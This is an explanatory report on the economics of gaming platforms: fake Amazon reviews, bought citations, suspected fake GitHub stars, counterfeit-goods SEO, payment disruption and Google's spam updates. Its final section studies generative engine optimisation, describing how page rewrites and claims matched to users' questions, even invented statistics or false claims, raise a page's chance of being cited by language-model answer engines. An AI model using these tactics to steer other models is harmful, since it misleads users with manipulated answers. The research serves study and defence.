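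Haghtalab and colleagues show that updating in batches is equivalent to waiting in this way. Batches can also let the designer plan what to try in each period and learn more from every round. In several of the settings they study, the total loss from the delay does not grow with the number of rounds, so it matters less over time. This result assumes the exploiter's opportunities do not keep changing, but a search engine meets new tricks all the time, and each one would remain usable until the next batch of fixes.

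Waiting to use a trick is also risky if other people might find it. A spammer who saves one for Christmas will earn nothing from it if a competitor uses it in November and the search engine blocks it. Where many exploiters work independently, this risk already gives them a reason to use their tricks early, so the designer has less to gain from delaying its updates.

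## Markets for fake reviews and citations, and how they are disrupted

The spammer who saved a trick for Christmas was comparing what it would earn at different times before the search engine blocked it. A similar calculation decides whether manipulation is worth starting at all. It pays while

daily revenue × days until removal > set-up cost + expected penalty

Revenue here means the extra money the manipulation brings in, minus the cost of supplying the extra customers. The expected penalty is the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting it.

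Suppose a seller spends $500 on fake reviews that bring in $40 a day, and faces no penalty. The seller breaks even after 12.5 days. The seller makes $700 if the reviews stay up for 30 days but loses $100 if they are removed after ten.

Detection can therefore deter sellers without being perfect. If the platform has a 10% chance of finding the reviews on any given day, they last ten days on average, and buying them loses money on average, though about 4% of such campaigns would still survive a month. Penalties also help. For example, a 20% chance of losing $2,000 adds $400 to the expected cost and raises the break-even point to 22.5 days.

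### How sellers buy Amazon reviews

*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) documents how sellers bought reviews for products on Amazon. The sellers recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups, which anyone could find by searching for "Amazon Review". During much of 2020 there were about 23 such groups on an average day, with around 16,000 members each. A recruit bought the product, posted a five-star review and received a refund through PayPal. For about 15% of products, the seller also offered cash, which averaged $6.24.

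Sellers tried to make these purchases look ordinary. They told recruits to search for the product instead of following a link, and to wait ten days before posting a review. They accepted only people in the United States who had reviewed things on Amazon before. Because the recruits bought the product, Amazon labelled their reviews "Verified Purchase".

From October 2019 to June 2020, research assistants identified about 1,500 products in the groups. The researchers treated a seller's first and last posts as the start and end of a campaign, and tracked each product's reviews, ratings and sales rank on Amazon. The campaign dates are approximate, since ratings began to rise about two weeks before the first post the team saw.

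The recruit's purchase is also a sale, so the seller gets most of the refund back. The seller loses the cost of making the product, Amazon's commission (c), the sales tax (t) and PayPal's fee (f), each of the last three being a share of the price. If the product's margin before commission is a share λ of its price, and the seller pays no extra cash, the number of additional genuine sales needed to pay for one fake review is

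(1 − λ + t + f + c)/(λ − c)

He and colleagues set t at 6.56%, f at 2.9% and c at 8% for many categories. If a $25 product costs $15 to make, a fake review costs its seller $19.37 and each genuine sale earns $8, so the review pays for itself after 2.4 sales. If the product costs $20 to make, the review costs $24.37 and each sale earns only $3, so the seller needs 8.1 sales. At a given price, a fake review is therefore a better investment when the product costs less to make.

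The formula also explains why sellers in this market rarely bought bad reviews of their rivals. They would have had to pay a rival's full price, and the customers the rival lost might have gone to another seller.

### What the reviews did for sales

The products averaged 4.4 stars when their sellers started recruiting reviewers, and their sales had often been falling. Most had been on Amazon for at least a month, and only 94 were newer.

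Once recruitment began, the number of new reviews each week nearly doubled, and their average rating rose by about 0.11 stars. Sales rose from around 16 units a week to roughly 20. But many sellers also cut their prices and advertised more, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the reviews.

He and colleagues estimated the effect of buying reviews on sales rank by using a purge in March 2020, when Amazon deleted far more reviews than usual. The sellers of 74 products had started recruiting reviewers around then, and their review counts hardly grew. The team compared these products with 1,307 others whose sellers started at other times, matching the two groups on age, ratings and number of reviews. Sales rank is a product's place in Amazon's best-seller list, so a lower number is better. The estimate implies that buying reviews outside the purge made a product's rank number about 31%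 lower than it would otherwise have been, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 14% to 45%. The text of the study gives 45.5%, which is the same gap as a percentage of the smaller number. When the researchers repeated the analysis as if the purge had happened four weeks earlier or later, the difference disappeared.

The purge is also evidence that quick deletion works. The sales ranks of the affected products kept worsening, by about 22%.

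After sellers stopped recruiting fake reviewers, sales fell and ratings dropped below where they had started. Two months after recruitment ended, more than 20% of ratings were one star for products that had been listed for less than 60 days when it began. The falling ratings are evidence against some economic models, which predict that good sellers will buy the most fake reviews, much as they might advertise to get noticed, and that shoppers would therefore lose little. However, some customers may have given one star to lower an average they considered inflated, so the ratings are an imperfect measure of how bad the products were.

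Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews for products known to be buying them. The share of fake reviews it caught is unknown, because the researchers could not tell which reviews were paid for or see those Amazon had blocked before publication. Amazon appears to have targeted fake reviews well, since deleted reviews averaged 4.65 stars and the rest 4.24.

Amazon's deletions were also slow. Deleted reviews had been up for more than 100 days on average, with a median of 53, while the median campaign lasted six days. If a fake review of the $25 product costs $15 to make and brings in one extra sale every ten days, it pays for itself in 24 days and has earned about $42 by day 53, more than twice its cost. Products also kept their better positions in Amazon's search results for at least two months after recruitment stopped. He and colleagues suggest that Amazon could demote these products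 in search results as an additional penalty.

### The US ban on fake reviews

The US Federal Trade Commission's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) raised the expected penalty for fake reviews when it took effect on 21 October 2024. According to National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026), businesses may not write, buy or sell fake reviews, or pay for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative. The rule also covers reviews by insiders who do not disclose their connection, review sites that a company secretly controls, the suppression of bad reviews, and fake followers and likes. Courts can impose civil penalties of over $53,000 per violation.

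In theory, the maximum penalty is a strong deterrent. A seller who spends $500 and earns $40 a day for 53 days makes a profit of $1,620, so a 3% chance of a single maximum penalty would nearly cancel it.

The real chance is probably much lower. According to Crowell & Moring's *Keeping it Real* (2025), the FTC first acted to enforce the rule on 22 December 2025, when it sent warning letters to ten unnamed companies. In April 2026 it brought a complaint against TruHeight, which sold supplements meant to make children taller. The FTC alleged that employees had written several thousand five-star reviews on the company's website. TruHeight settled, and under the FTC's final order it will pay $750,000 of a $4 million judgment because it cannot afford the rest.

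Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule* describes a May 2026 complaint against Premium Home Service, which allegedly posed as local repair firms but employed no technicians. In October, the FTC sued Digital Forensics, which offered help to victims of sexual blackmail. The company allegedly paid rideshare drivers to write reviews and to photograph its paperwork in different places, as if it had done work there.

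In the same month, the FTC accused GovAssist, a passport service, of advertising fabricated reviews on another site, but it relied on its general power against deception rather than the rule. The Legal 500's *FTC’s Actions Against Fake Reviews In GovAssist And Digital Forensics* (2026) points out that the rule's provisions on fake reviews apply only to those who wrote, created, bought or sold them, and the complaint does not identify who did.

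In all these cases, the FTC alleged that the fake reviews supported a larger deception. A seller of ordinary phone cases who buys fifty reviews is a less likely target. Many sellers who buy reviews are also hard for the FTC to reach. Of the products in He and colleagues' study that could be matched to US trademark records, 84% had sellers in China.

In 2024 the FTC barred Rytr, an AI writing service, from generating reviews. LexBlog reports that the agency later reviewed the case and decided that its complaint had not met the legal requirements. AI writing software makes little difference to the cost of a review in the Facebook groups, where the product is the main expense. It matters more on sites that publish reviews without checking for a purchase, because writing is most of the work there.

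### Bought citations

Citations were meant to acknowledge useful work, but universities also use them to judge scientists. In *Google Scholar is manipulatable*, Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024) surveyed faculty at highly ranked universities and confirmed that evaluators widely use Google Scholar, a free academic search engine that counts citations. While examining about 1.6 million Scholar profiles for signs of fraud, the team found a service that sold citations. Posing as a fictional author, they bought 50 citations from it.

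The purchase proves that citations are sold in bulk, but one purchase cannot show how many scientists buy them. *The Google Scholar Experiment* (Delgado López-Cózar, Robinson-García and Torres-Salinas, 2013) had already shown that Google Scholar could be made to index false papers, and that the citations in them raised real researchers' counts.

Fifty bought citations can double a scientist's *h-index*, the largest number h for which they have h papers with at least h citations each. If someone has ten papers with five citations each, five more citations per paper would raise their h-index from 5 to 10, while putting all 50 on one paper would leave it at 5. The seller needs only five fake papers, each citing all ten. Investigators could look for this pattern, since honest citations seldom come from so few sources.

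Journals can game a similar number. A journal's *impact factor* is the number of citations in one year to what it published in the previous two, divided by the number of articles it published in those two years. Suppose a journal published 100 articles in that period and received 200 citations to them, for an impact factor of 2. If its editor pressures contributors into adding two citations to those articles in each of 50 new papers, the impact factor rises to 3.

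Clarivate, which publishes impact factors, excludes journals from its annual list for excessive self-citation. Editors can evade this check by arranging for two journals to cite each other, so Clarivate excludes journals for that too. A journal that loses its impact factor may be much worse off than one with an honest impact factor of 2, so exclusion can deter editors even if Clarivate misses many cases.

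### Suspected fake stars

Users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, can give a project a star. People take a large number of stars as a sign that a project is popular and trustworthy, so some owners buy stars. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (2024) describes StarScout, a program that looks for unusual patterns of starring, such as an account that does almost nothing except give a few stars, or a group of accounts that star the same projects at about the same time.

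Many of StarScout's steps use a minimum of 50 stars, which the researchers chose by judgement because the data were too large to test other values thoroughly. A buyer who knew the threshold might escape detection by ordering fewer than 50.

Even if 99% of the projects StarScout flagged for buying stars had bought them, around 180 would have been flagged wrongly. The researchers consider its evidence good enough to measure the problem but not to punish anyone. Punishment would usually require private information that only GitHub has, such as users' IP addresses.

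When cheating is rare, a detector with a low error rate can still flag many innocent projects. Suppose 200 of 10,000 projects have bought stars, and a detector finds 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. It flags 180 projects that bought stars and 98 that didn't, so more than a third of the flagged projects are innocent. A platform can wait for better evidence before it acts, but buyers keep earning revenue in the meantime.

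### Removing results and seizing domains

Removal works badly when the exploiter can easily replace what the designer removed. For example, Facebook periodically deleted the groups where sellers recruited reviewers, but new ones soon appeared.

*Search + Seizure* (Wang, Der and colleagues, 2014) studied a larger case, the sale of counterfeit luxury goods through Google. A fake handbag sold for $250 and typically cost as little as $20 to make. The sellers filled search results with doorway pages, most of them on hacked websites, that led shoppers to online stores. Many doorways displayed the store in a frame that covered the whole page. Google's crawler could detect this only by running the page's code as a browser does, which takes a lot of computation to do for the entire web.

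The researchers searched for 16 brands and product types over eight months and found 2.7 million such results, leading to more than 7,400 stores. At their peak, these results made up 31% to 42% of the top 100 for the five most heavily targeted brands or product types. The team also placed occasional test orders. Because a store numbered its orders in sequence, the gap between two order numbers gave an upper limit on how many other people had ordered in between.

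Orders rose and fell with a campaign's presence in the search results, which suggests that demotion can work. One campaign lost most of its places in the top 100 in December 2013, and its stores later stopped processing orders. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether Google had demoted the pages or the campaign had given up. Google may also have to demote pages well below the top ten, because another campaign's orders held steady when it had almost no results in the top ten but hundreds in the top 100 for most of March 2014.

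Google's warning that a site "may be hacked" was less effective. It appeared on only 2.5% of the counterfeit sellers' search results, partly because Google usually labelled a site's home page and not the inner pages where the doorways were. For doorways that the team could date, Google took an average of 13 to 32 days to add the label.

Brand owners could also ask a court to seize a store's domain name. A new domain cost a few dollars and took minutes to register, while a seizure cost 50 to 100 times as much and took days or weeks. Lawyers therefore seized domains in batches of hundreds or thousands. Two firms seized nearly 40,000 between February 2012 and July 2014, but only 290 of those domains belonged to stores the researchers had reached through Google.

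Store owners often responded to a seizure within days by redirecting visitors from their doorways to another domain. One store selling fake Chanel bags had already moved before its first domain was seized on 11 July 2014. It made roughly one sale for every 151 visits, or at most about 620 sales in July and August. The gross margin on the typical handbag was $230, so the store would have made at most about $2,300 a day, enough to pay for a new domain within minutes.

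The break-even condition assumes that removal destroys everything the exploiter paid for. Suppose that $490 of the $500 set-up cost was spent on doorways and only $10 on the store's domain. If brand owners seize the domain every ten days but leave the doorways alone, the store's owner buys two replacement domains in a month and makes a profit of $680, compared with $700 without any seizures.

Seizures have since grown. The US immigration and customs agency, ICE (2019), announced that it and its partners had seized more than a million domains in the year to December 2019. Like the count of rat tails in Hanoi, that figure measures effort more than success, because a counterfeiter who replaces each lost domain gives the authorities another to seize.

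### Making identities expensive

Making each account or site more expensive to create raises the set-up cost for anyone who needs many of them. A spammer who earns $40 a day for 30 days will give up once the set-up cost exceeds $1,200. A platform that treats all identities alike needs some such cost, according to the theorem on fake identities.

Amazon's "Verified Purchase" label imposes a cost of this kind, because a reviewer has to buy the product. That cost accounts for most of the $19.37 the seller pays in the earlier example. But the label does little to help shoppers identify fakes, because 98% of the reviews Amazon deleted carried it, compared with 96% of those it kept.

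Exploiters can also use identities that other people built. The review sellers recruited people with real shopping histories, and the counterfeiters broke into sites that already ranked well. A fee for new accounts or domains would have had little effect on either group, but honest newcomers would have had to pay it.

### Cutting off payment

A seller may have many domains and accounts but must still receive customers' money. *Click Trajectories* (2011), a study by researchers at ICSI, a Californian computer science institute, and the University of California, San Diego, traced how this money reached sellers who advertised through spam. The researchers collected three months of spam, mostly email, and bought some of the advertised drugs, herbal remedies, replica watches and software. They then asked which of the spammers' suppliers would be hardest to replace.

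| What the spammer needs | How concentrated supply was | How easily a spammer could switch |
|---|---|---|
| Domain registrar | One company had registered almost 40% of the advertised domains | About 900 accredited registrars, with domains under $1 each in bulk |
| Web host | One company hosted over 10% of the web servers | Thousands of hosts and millions of hacked computers |
| Bank that accepts card payments | Three banks handled over 95% of the advertised goods | Few willing banks, and days or weeks to open an account |

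The largest registrar's customers could have moved to another one almost immediately, so its market share alone did not make it a good target. By contrast, few banks would knowingly take such business. Payment firms that offered quicker accounts still needed at least five days to set one up, and they held back some of the money in case of trouble.

The 95% figure is partly extrapolated. The researchers had transaction details for 76 purchases, which went through 13 banks, and assumed that every site in the same sales programme used the same bank. Over the next four months, many programmes kept their banks but many others changed, so switching was slow but possible.

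These businesses had little room for extra costs. Savage (2013) reported that one such programme made a profit of 16.3% of revenue. If a bank closed the account of a programme with that margin and kept a sixth of the money that had passed through it, the programme would have made no profit on those sales.

The team proposed that card networks refuse to settle payments to known spammers' accounts. Discover's *How to Stop Spammers* notes that similar restrictions already applied to some online gambling, but that the idea raises civil liberties questions. Trademark owners later tried a version of it by making test purchases and complaining to the card networks, and banks closed some of the sellers' accounts.

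Some markets don't depend on a few shared accounts. The counterfeit stores that Wang and colleagues studied each dealt with payment processors individually instead of through a central programme. In the market for fake Amazon reviews, the reviewer pays for the product through Amazon as any shopper would, and the only suspicious transfer is the refund they receive through PayPal. PayPal would probably find it hard to distinguish that refund from an ordinary repayment between two people.

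## Who has been winning in web search

Spam may be filling a growing share of search results, search engines may be slowly getting rid of it, or it may keep coming back between crackdowns. Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024), in *Is Google Getting Worse?*, tried to find out which by collecting results for the same searches for about a year. Many people had complained that product searches returned mostly thin pages written to make money, but the evidence was anecdotal.

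### A year of product searches

The researchers wrote 7,392 queries of the form "best" plus a type of product, from "best headphones" to "best anvils". They collected the top 20 results from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, a privacy service that passes on Google's results. They first did this on 24 August 2022, then repeated it about every two weeks from 26 October 2022 until 19 September 2023, gathering 6.6 million results in all.

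For comparison, the researchers ran the queries on ChatNoir, a research search engine that uses a simple word-based method. It searches ClueWeb22, a fixed collection of 200 million popular web pages. Publishers have little reason to optimise their pages for ChatNoir, so its results give some idea of what a search engine finds when nobody is trying to manipulate its rankings.

They mainly counted *affiliate links*, which earn a page's owner a commission when a reader clicks through to a shop or buys something there. Careful reviewers use these links too, so the links alone are not a sign of spam. But the owner earns the commission whether or not the reviewer has handled the product.

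| Where the pages came from | Pages with affiliate links | Pages classed as reviews | Affiliate pages per 100 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, through Startpage | 29% | 54% | 54 |
| Bing | 42% | 59% | 71 |
| DuckDuckGo | 41% | 59% | 69 |
| ChatNoir | 18% | 39% | 46 |
| ClueWeb22 as a whole | 2.35% | 7% | 34 |

The 2.35% figure makes the search engines look worse than they are, because most web pages are not reviews and have nothing to sell. The last column allows for this by dividing the first percentage by the second. By that measure Google is fairly close to ChatNoir, and Bing is further away. Much of the gap between Google and ChatNoir arises because Google returned more reviews, which is what the searcher wanted. The ratios are rough, since some pages with affiliate links are not reviews, and the program that identified reviews from their headings was right only 79% of the time.

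The study's abstract claims that most search results use affiliate marketing, which does not fit figures of 29% to 42%. The introduction claims only that most high-ranking product reviews use it, and those figures are at least consistent with that.

On average, pages near the top of the results had more affiliate links than pages lower down, and they were longer and more repetitive. These patterns were very strong in the averages for each position, but too weak to predict where any single page would rank.

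Two of the researchers also sorted the most common sites by hand. They classed 4 of 45 sites in Google's results as spam, compared with 14 of 62 in Bing's and 19 of 62 in DuckDuckGo's. Another seven in Google's results were *review farms*, which publish large numbers of superficial reviews. Only one of the 45 was a dedicated site that seriously tested products. They initially agreed on 76% of the classifications, and some disagreements were over whether a site was a review farm or plain spam.

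### What followed Google's updates

Google made eleven substantial updates to its ranking during the study. Spam sites usually disappeared quickly, especially after one of these updates. Review farms lasted longer, but often dropped out of the results after an update, at least for a while.

Bevendorff and colleagues tracked the pages with the most affiliate links using the 95th percentile, the number of affiliate links that only one page in twenty exceeded. In Google's results, this number fell sharply after September 2022, again after an update in February 2023, and slightly after one in April. Between updates, pages with many affiliate links slowly became more common again. In Bing's results, the number kept rising until about January 2023, then fell by almost 70% between February and August, though it was still fairly high at the end.

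Bing reveals less about its updates, so the researchers could not tell whether it had cracked down on these pages or had benefited from Google's efforts. A spammer who earns most of their money through Google may shut down a site that Google has demoted, which also removes it from Bing's results.

The largest effect came from two Google updates in August and September 2022, after which several spam sites disappeared entirely. But the researchers collected no data between 24 August and 26 October. A *core update*, Google's term for a broad revision of its ranking systems, also ran from 12 to 26 September, according to the list of past updates in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google November 2026 Broad Core Update Is Done Rolling Out* (2026). The researchers therefore cannot separate the effects of the three updates.

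Some sites would also have disappeared soon after an update by chance. Bevendorff and colleagues count a disappearance as following an update if it happened up to two weeks later. With eleven updates, those two-week periods could cover 22 of the study's 56 weeks. The repeated falls in affiliate links are better evidence that the updates worked.

Some spam sites at first looked like legitimate review sites, then switched to publishing masses of listings copied from Amazon. Others were on domains that someone had probably bought or hijacked. Magazines were the largest group among sites that newly reached the 30 most common. Bevendorff and colleagues suspect that adding a section of low-quality reviews to a respected magazine is a good way to make money. An update that removes obvious spam may leave those sections in place.

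### Had Google got worse?

Bevendorff and colleagues write in their introduction that search engines "seem to lose the cat-and-mouse game that is SEO spam". But in their conclusion, they write that Google's results seem to have improved somewhat since the study began, at least in the amount of affiliate spam. They consider the cycle the most likely of the three possible trends they set out.

The press mostly reported the more pessimistic statement, as in 404 Media's *Google Search Really Has Gotten Worse, Researchers Find*. Barry Schwartz of Search Engine Roundtable (2024) doubted that a similar headline on Mashable matched the study. Search Engine Land's *New research study asks if Google Search is getting worse* reported both statements.

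The best evidence of decline is that the vocabulary of pages returned by all three commercial search engines became steadily more repetitive. The researchers measured this by dividing the number of different words on a page by its total number of words. Longer texts tend to score lower because they reuse common words, so longer pages could explain part of the fall. The ratio is also a crude measure of quality, since a good comparison of ten kettles has to repeat the word "kettle" many times.

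Product reviews are also a narrow test because they attract more commercial spam than most subjects, so the results are weak evidence about searches for news or medical advice. Google may show its own users different results from those that Startpage passes on. The researchers measured words, links and layout but did not ask searchers whether the pages had helped them. The study began after people had started complaining, so it cannot show whether Google's results were better five years earlier.

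### The 2024 rules on mass-produced pages

In September 2023, Google's advice to site owners stopped describing helpful content as "written by people" and began describing it as "created for people". The search consultant Lily Ray recalls in Search Engine Journal's *Prediction* that many site owners took this as permission to publish AI-written pages in bulk. Six months later, on 5 March 2024, Google began a core update that took 45 days, the longest on record, and announced three new spam policies:

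- *Scaled content abuse* is producing many pages mainly to rank well, whether people or programs write them.
- *Site reputation abuse* is publishing someone else's pages on a respected site so that they benefit from its ranking.
- *Expired domain abuse* is the old trick of buying a lapsed domain for the ranking its previous owner earned.

Google said that the update reduced low-quality, unoriginal content in its results by 45%. That figure depends on Google's own definition of low quality.

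In October 2023, March 2024 and September 2024, Robertson, Williams and colleagues ran 1.4 million queries that people had shared on social media, for an independent comparison published as *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025). They judged each result by an existing quality score for its website. The average score rose only from 0.782 to 0.792, although Google completed three core updates and two spam updates during the study. Comparing results for the same query across dates showed an improvement of only 0.5%.

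This does not refute Google's 45%, because the two figures measure different things. Robertson and colleagues scored whole websites, so they would miss a thousand thin pages on a respected newspaper's site. Their average could also hide a large improvement in one kind of search, such as product searches. But it gives no sign that Google's results as a whole improved much.

In the first two rounds, they also found a Google banner on a few results pages warning that the results might not be reliable. By September 2024 the banner had disappeared, and Google had apparently abandoned it, although many of the same queries still returned low-quality sites.

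### The spam updates of 2026

Google runs automated systems that constantly look for spam, and it calls a notable improvement to them a *spam update*. It released one in 2025 and four in 2026. The durations in the table come from Search Engine Journal's *Google Completes September 2026 Spam Update After Nearly 14 Days* (2026), and the start dates for June to September come from Search Engine Journal's *Google's November 2026 Core Update Starts Rolling Out* (2026).

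| Start of spam update | Time since the previous one started | Time to complete |
|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | | About 27 days |
| March 2026 | 6 to 7 months | 19.5 hours |
| 24 June 2026 | 3 to 4 months | 2 days |
| 18 August 2026 | 55 days | 3 days |
| 24 September 2026 | 37 days | 14 days |

The intervals shortened each time, but the pattern did not last. By 10 November, 47 days after the September update began, Google had not announced another spam update. Search Engine Roundtable's *December 2026 Google Webmaster Report* (2026) lists core updates for the following weeks but no spam update. Core updates have not become more frequent either. Google released two in 2022, four each in 2023 and 2024, three in 2025 and three in 2026 by the end of November.

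More frequent spam updates could mean that Google is responding faster, has more spam to deal with, or is dividing the same work into smaller updates. The number of updates alone is not enough to tell which. When Google released Panda and Penguin, it said what share of searches each affected, but it would not give a figure for the September 2026 update, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google September 2026 Spam Update Is Done Rolling Out* (2026).

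The analytics firm Diib examined 32,569 websites during the first three days of that update. It found that 10% of them, about twice the usual proportion, lost at least half of their share of visits from unpaid Google search compared with a week earlier. Diib could not tell which of these sites Google had identified as spam, so the figure does not show whether the update demoted the right sites.

### The large update that Lily Ray predicted

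On 4 October 2026, Ray published a prediction that a massive Google update was coming soon. Rijo (2026) points out in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* that Ray has a commercial interest in the subject. She runs a search consultancy and is a vice-president at another firm, and consultancies like hers sell help to sites that Google has demoted. In December 2025, three months before the March spam update, she had also predicted a crackdown on AI-generated content.

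Ray's evidence came largely from Google's guidance. On 1 October, Google added that it was "critical" for publishers to check all AI-generated content by hand. It also described invented authors as a form of deception. At an event in Barcelona, Google's Gary Illyes said that mass-produced content was becoming a bigger problem than link spam. Ray lists earlier updates that followed similar hints, including Panda, which came a month after Google acknowledged complaints about content farms.

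A list made by starting with large updates and looking back for hints leaves out any hints that no large update followed. Updates are also so frequent that one will soon follow almost any hint. Between late March and 10 November 2026, Google never went more than 55 days without starting a core or spam update. On any day in that period, a prediction that one would start within eight weeks would have been correct.

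Ray made a more specific prediction, that something unusually large was coming. Google ran a core update from 10 to 24 November. It called this "a regular update", as it had the one in March, and did not say what the update targeted.

Some of the pages Ray had warned about did lose visibility. She shared a chart of six unnamed sites with sections that repeated one template thousands of times, such as a page for every telephone area code. Visibility fell sharply for those sections but held up for the sites' main product pages. But according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Confirms November 2026 Core Update Is Complete* (2026), Ray described these as "the exact same SEO issues" that had hurt sites in core updates for years.

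Search Engine Journal's *The Panda-Style Update Happened* (2026) collects other measurements. Diib found that 6.3% of about 32,000 sites lost at least 30% of their search visits in the second week, compared with the usual 3.7%. In Germany, the search analytics firm Sistrix found losses for forums, including about 10% for Reddit, and gains for dictionaries and databases. A crackdown on mass-produced spam would not explain the forums' losses. An update came and hurt some of the pages Ray had in mind, but there is little evidence that it was as massive as she expected.

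Another of Ray's examples suggests that such pages can pay even if Google eventually demotes them. One company put mass-produced definition pages on a subdomain, a separate section with its own web address. The pages attracted searchers for about a year before their visibility crashed in November, and the main site kept its rankings. At $40 a day, the figure from the earlier example of fake reviews, a year of visibility would be worth $14,600.

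Google announced a further core update for December, meant to improve results for long, complex questions and for people who have turned on personalisation. A spokesperson told Search Engine Roundtable that the update was "not imminent" (*Google Preannounces December 2026 Core Update*, 2026). Google linked its new practice of giving notice to requirements from the UK's competition regulator. The Polish trade article *Google zapowiada z wyprzedzeniem grudniową aktualizację wyszukiwarki* (2026) reports that Google must give at least 30 working days' notice of changes that publishers can prepare for. Spammers could also use this notice to prepare, although the December announcement came only a month ahead and described the update's aims broadly.

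### Why outsiders now find it harder to measure

Firms called *rank trackers* collect Google's results automatically and sell the data to site owners. In September 2026, they began to receive results pages that lacked many of the usual sites. The tracking company Nozzle classed a first page as altered if fewer than half of the usual sites appeared anywhere in the results it collected. Search Engine Journal's *How Rank Trackers Say They Handle Suspect Google Results* reports that the share of altered pages rose from 0.17% in late August and early September to 8.7% between 13 September and 21 October.

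These are a vendor's own figures, and Google has not confirmed that it is targeting rank trackers. Google has said only that its measures are meant to curb abusive behaviour, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google's AI Distillation Reports Add New Context To SERP Poisoning* (2026). Unreliable results make it harder for optimisers to learn what Google rewards. They would also make it harder for researchers to repeat a study like Bevendorff and colleagues', which collected its results automatically.

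Without new measurements of that kind, claims about the past two years rely heavily on practitioners' impressions. For example, Search Engine Journal's *Why Google's Spam Problem Is Getting Worse* argues that Google is losing to AI-written pages and reused domains because it is spending its money on AI products instead of on fighting spam. That is plausible, since AI has made thin pages much cheaper to write, but spam filters may also have improved.

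### The proxy treadmill

John and colleagues call the repeated cycle of exploitation and correction the *proxy treadmill*. They expect it to cause instability, inflation and growing complexity.

In the study by Robertson and colleagues, only about a third of the pages returned for a query were still there roughly five months later, while average quality barely changed. This pattern is consistent with a treadmill, in which results keep changing without getting much better. But not all of the turnover comes from gaming, because results also change when people publish new pages and old information goes out of date.

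The evidence for inflation is weaker. Inflation would mean that pages need ever higher scores to keep the same place, as when all ten plumbers copy the same trick. Bevendorff and colleagues cite an estimate that at least 80% of web pages use some search engine optimisation, but a single estimate cannot show a rise. The fall in affiliate links is not evidence against inflation, because publishers use those links to earn money from a high rank, and search engines have no obvious reason to reward them. A better test would apply one fixed scoring rule to pages from different years. Vasilisky and colleagues' study of pages from 2008 came close to this, but it covered only one year, and their selection of pages may explain part of the increase in query words.

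The growth in complexity is easier to see. Search engines began by counting words, and by 2024 Google had documented more than 14,000 attributes. It also added three written policies in 2024 and clarified in May 2026 that its spam policies also cover AI-generated answers. Spam is only one cause, since Google also added features for personalisation, maps and much else. But each rule against gaming is one more for honest publishers to read and follow. A plumber with one website has to do that alone, while a large spam operation can spread the work over thousands of pages.

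## Manipulating answers written by language models

An *AI answer engine*, such as ChatGPT with web search or Google's AI Overviews, retrieves pages much as an ordinary search engine does. A language model then uses them to write an answer. Many people never open the source pages, so site owners want the answer to cite or recommend their sites. Changing content for that purpose is called *generative engine optimisation* (GEO).

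### Five steps and their proxies

An answer engine typically works in five steps, and each relies on a different proxy for usefulness.

| Step | What happens | Proxy | What a publisher can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query expansion | A model turns the question into several searches | The wording of those searches, in place of what the person wants to know | The phrases on the page |
| Retrieval | A program picks perhaps 100 passages from an index | Shared words or similar meaning, often with links and other ranking features | Title, headings, description, links |
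| Reranking | A model compares each passage with the question and keeps about ten | Predicted relevance | How directly the passage answers |
| Reading | The program cuts the text to fit a limit | Position in the text, or similarity to the question | Where on the page a claim appears |
| Writing | A model decides what to say and which pages to cite | Whatever makes the model likely to repeat a text | Tone, figures, quotations, claims |

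The early steps are often ordinary web search. Microsoft's Copilot relies on Bing for them, as Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *SAGEO Arena*, point out. They built a test engine whose retrieval step gives each passage the score

Σ 1/(κ + rank)

The sum covers five parts of a page: its title, short description, headings, machine-readable labels and the passage itself. Each rank is the passage's position when the engine compares only that part with the query, and κ is a constant. If κ is 60, a passage that ranks 40th on all five parts scores 0.050. Reaching first place on any one part raises the score to 0.056. A six-word title therefore counts as much as the whole passage, and it is much easier to change.

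Later steps have sharp cut-offs. A page that slips from tenth to eleventh in a list of links loses some visitors, but in Kim and colleagues' engine it cannot contribute to the answer, because the model that writes the answer receives only the first ten pages.

### The first GEO experiments

The term "generative engine optimization" comes from a 2024 paper by Aggarwal and colleagues, *GEO: Generative Engine Optimization*. According to *C-SEO Bench* (2025), they collected 1,000 questions with five web pages for each, then changed the style of a page and measured its visibility in the answer by word count. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) report in *SCI-Defense* that adding citations, quotations or statistics increased visibility by up to about 40%.

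The language model received the five pages directly, so the experiment tested only the last steps. A page also gains this visibility partly at the expense of the others. If an answer stays at 200 words and one page's share rises from 40 words to 56, the other four lose 16 words between them.

Adding a relevant, accurate statistic to a page helps readers, but an invented one may influence the model just as much. *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that models are most easily influenced by text that closely matches the user's question. If a shop claims to sell the best and cheapest smartphones, a model is likely to recommend it to people who ask for exactly that, even if the claim is false. Matching a page to likely searches has long been accepted practice in search engine optimisation, so a filter for manipulation might have to check whether the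 page's claims are true.

### Rewriting for one step can hurt at another

Kim and colleagues tested all the steps after query expansion, using 171,003 web pages and 2,700 questions. For each question, they randomly chose one of the pages that reached the writing model. Another model rewrote the page without seeing the question, and the researchers put the new version in the index and ran the search again. They tried ten styles of rewriting, eight of them from the 2024 paper. The table shows the averages.

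| What the model rewrote | In the top 20 at retrieval | In the top ten after reranking | Cited in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58% | 100% | 50% |
| Main text | 53% | 84% | 47% |
| Title, description, headings and labels | 71% | 83% | 52% |
| Both | 67% | 75% | 48% |

Rewriting the main text made pages harder to find, partly because it replaced common words with rare ones. In one case "sleeping" became "somnolence", which few people search for. The falls after reranking look worse than they are because the researchers selected only pages that were already in the top ten, so even random changes could only push pages out.

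The damage also depends on the retrieval method. One style, based on rules learned from the pages that answer engines tend to cite, cut the share of pages in the top 20 from 58% to 37%. With a retriever that compares meaning instead of words, the share fell only from 68% to 66%.

An optimiser who understands the steps an engine follows to produce an answer can get pages cited more often. Kim and colleagues raised the citation rate from 50% to 58% by putting key names and numbers in the titles and descriptions and adapting the rest of the page to the later steps. Titles and headings helped the engine find a page, but the answers drew mostly on the main text.

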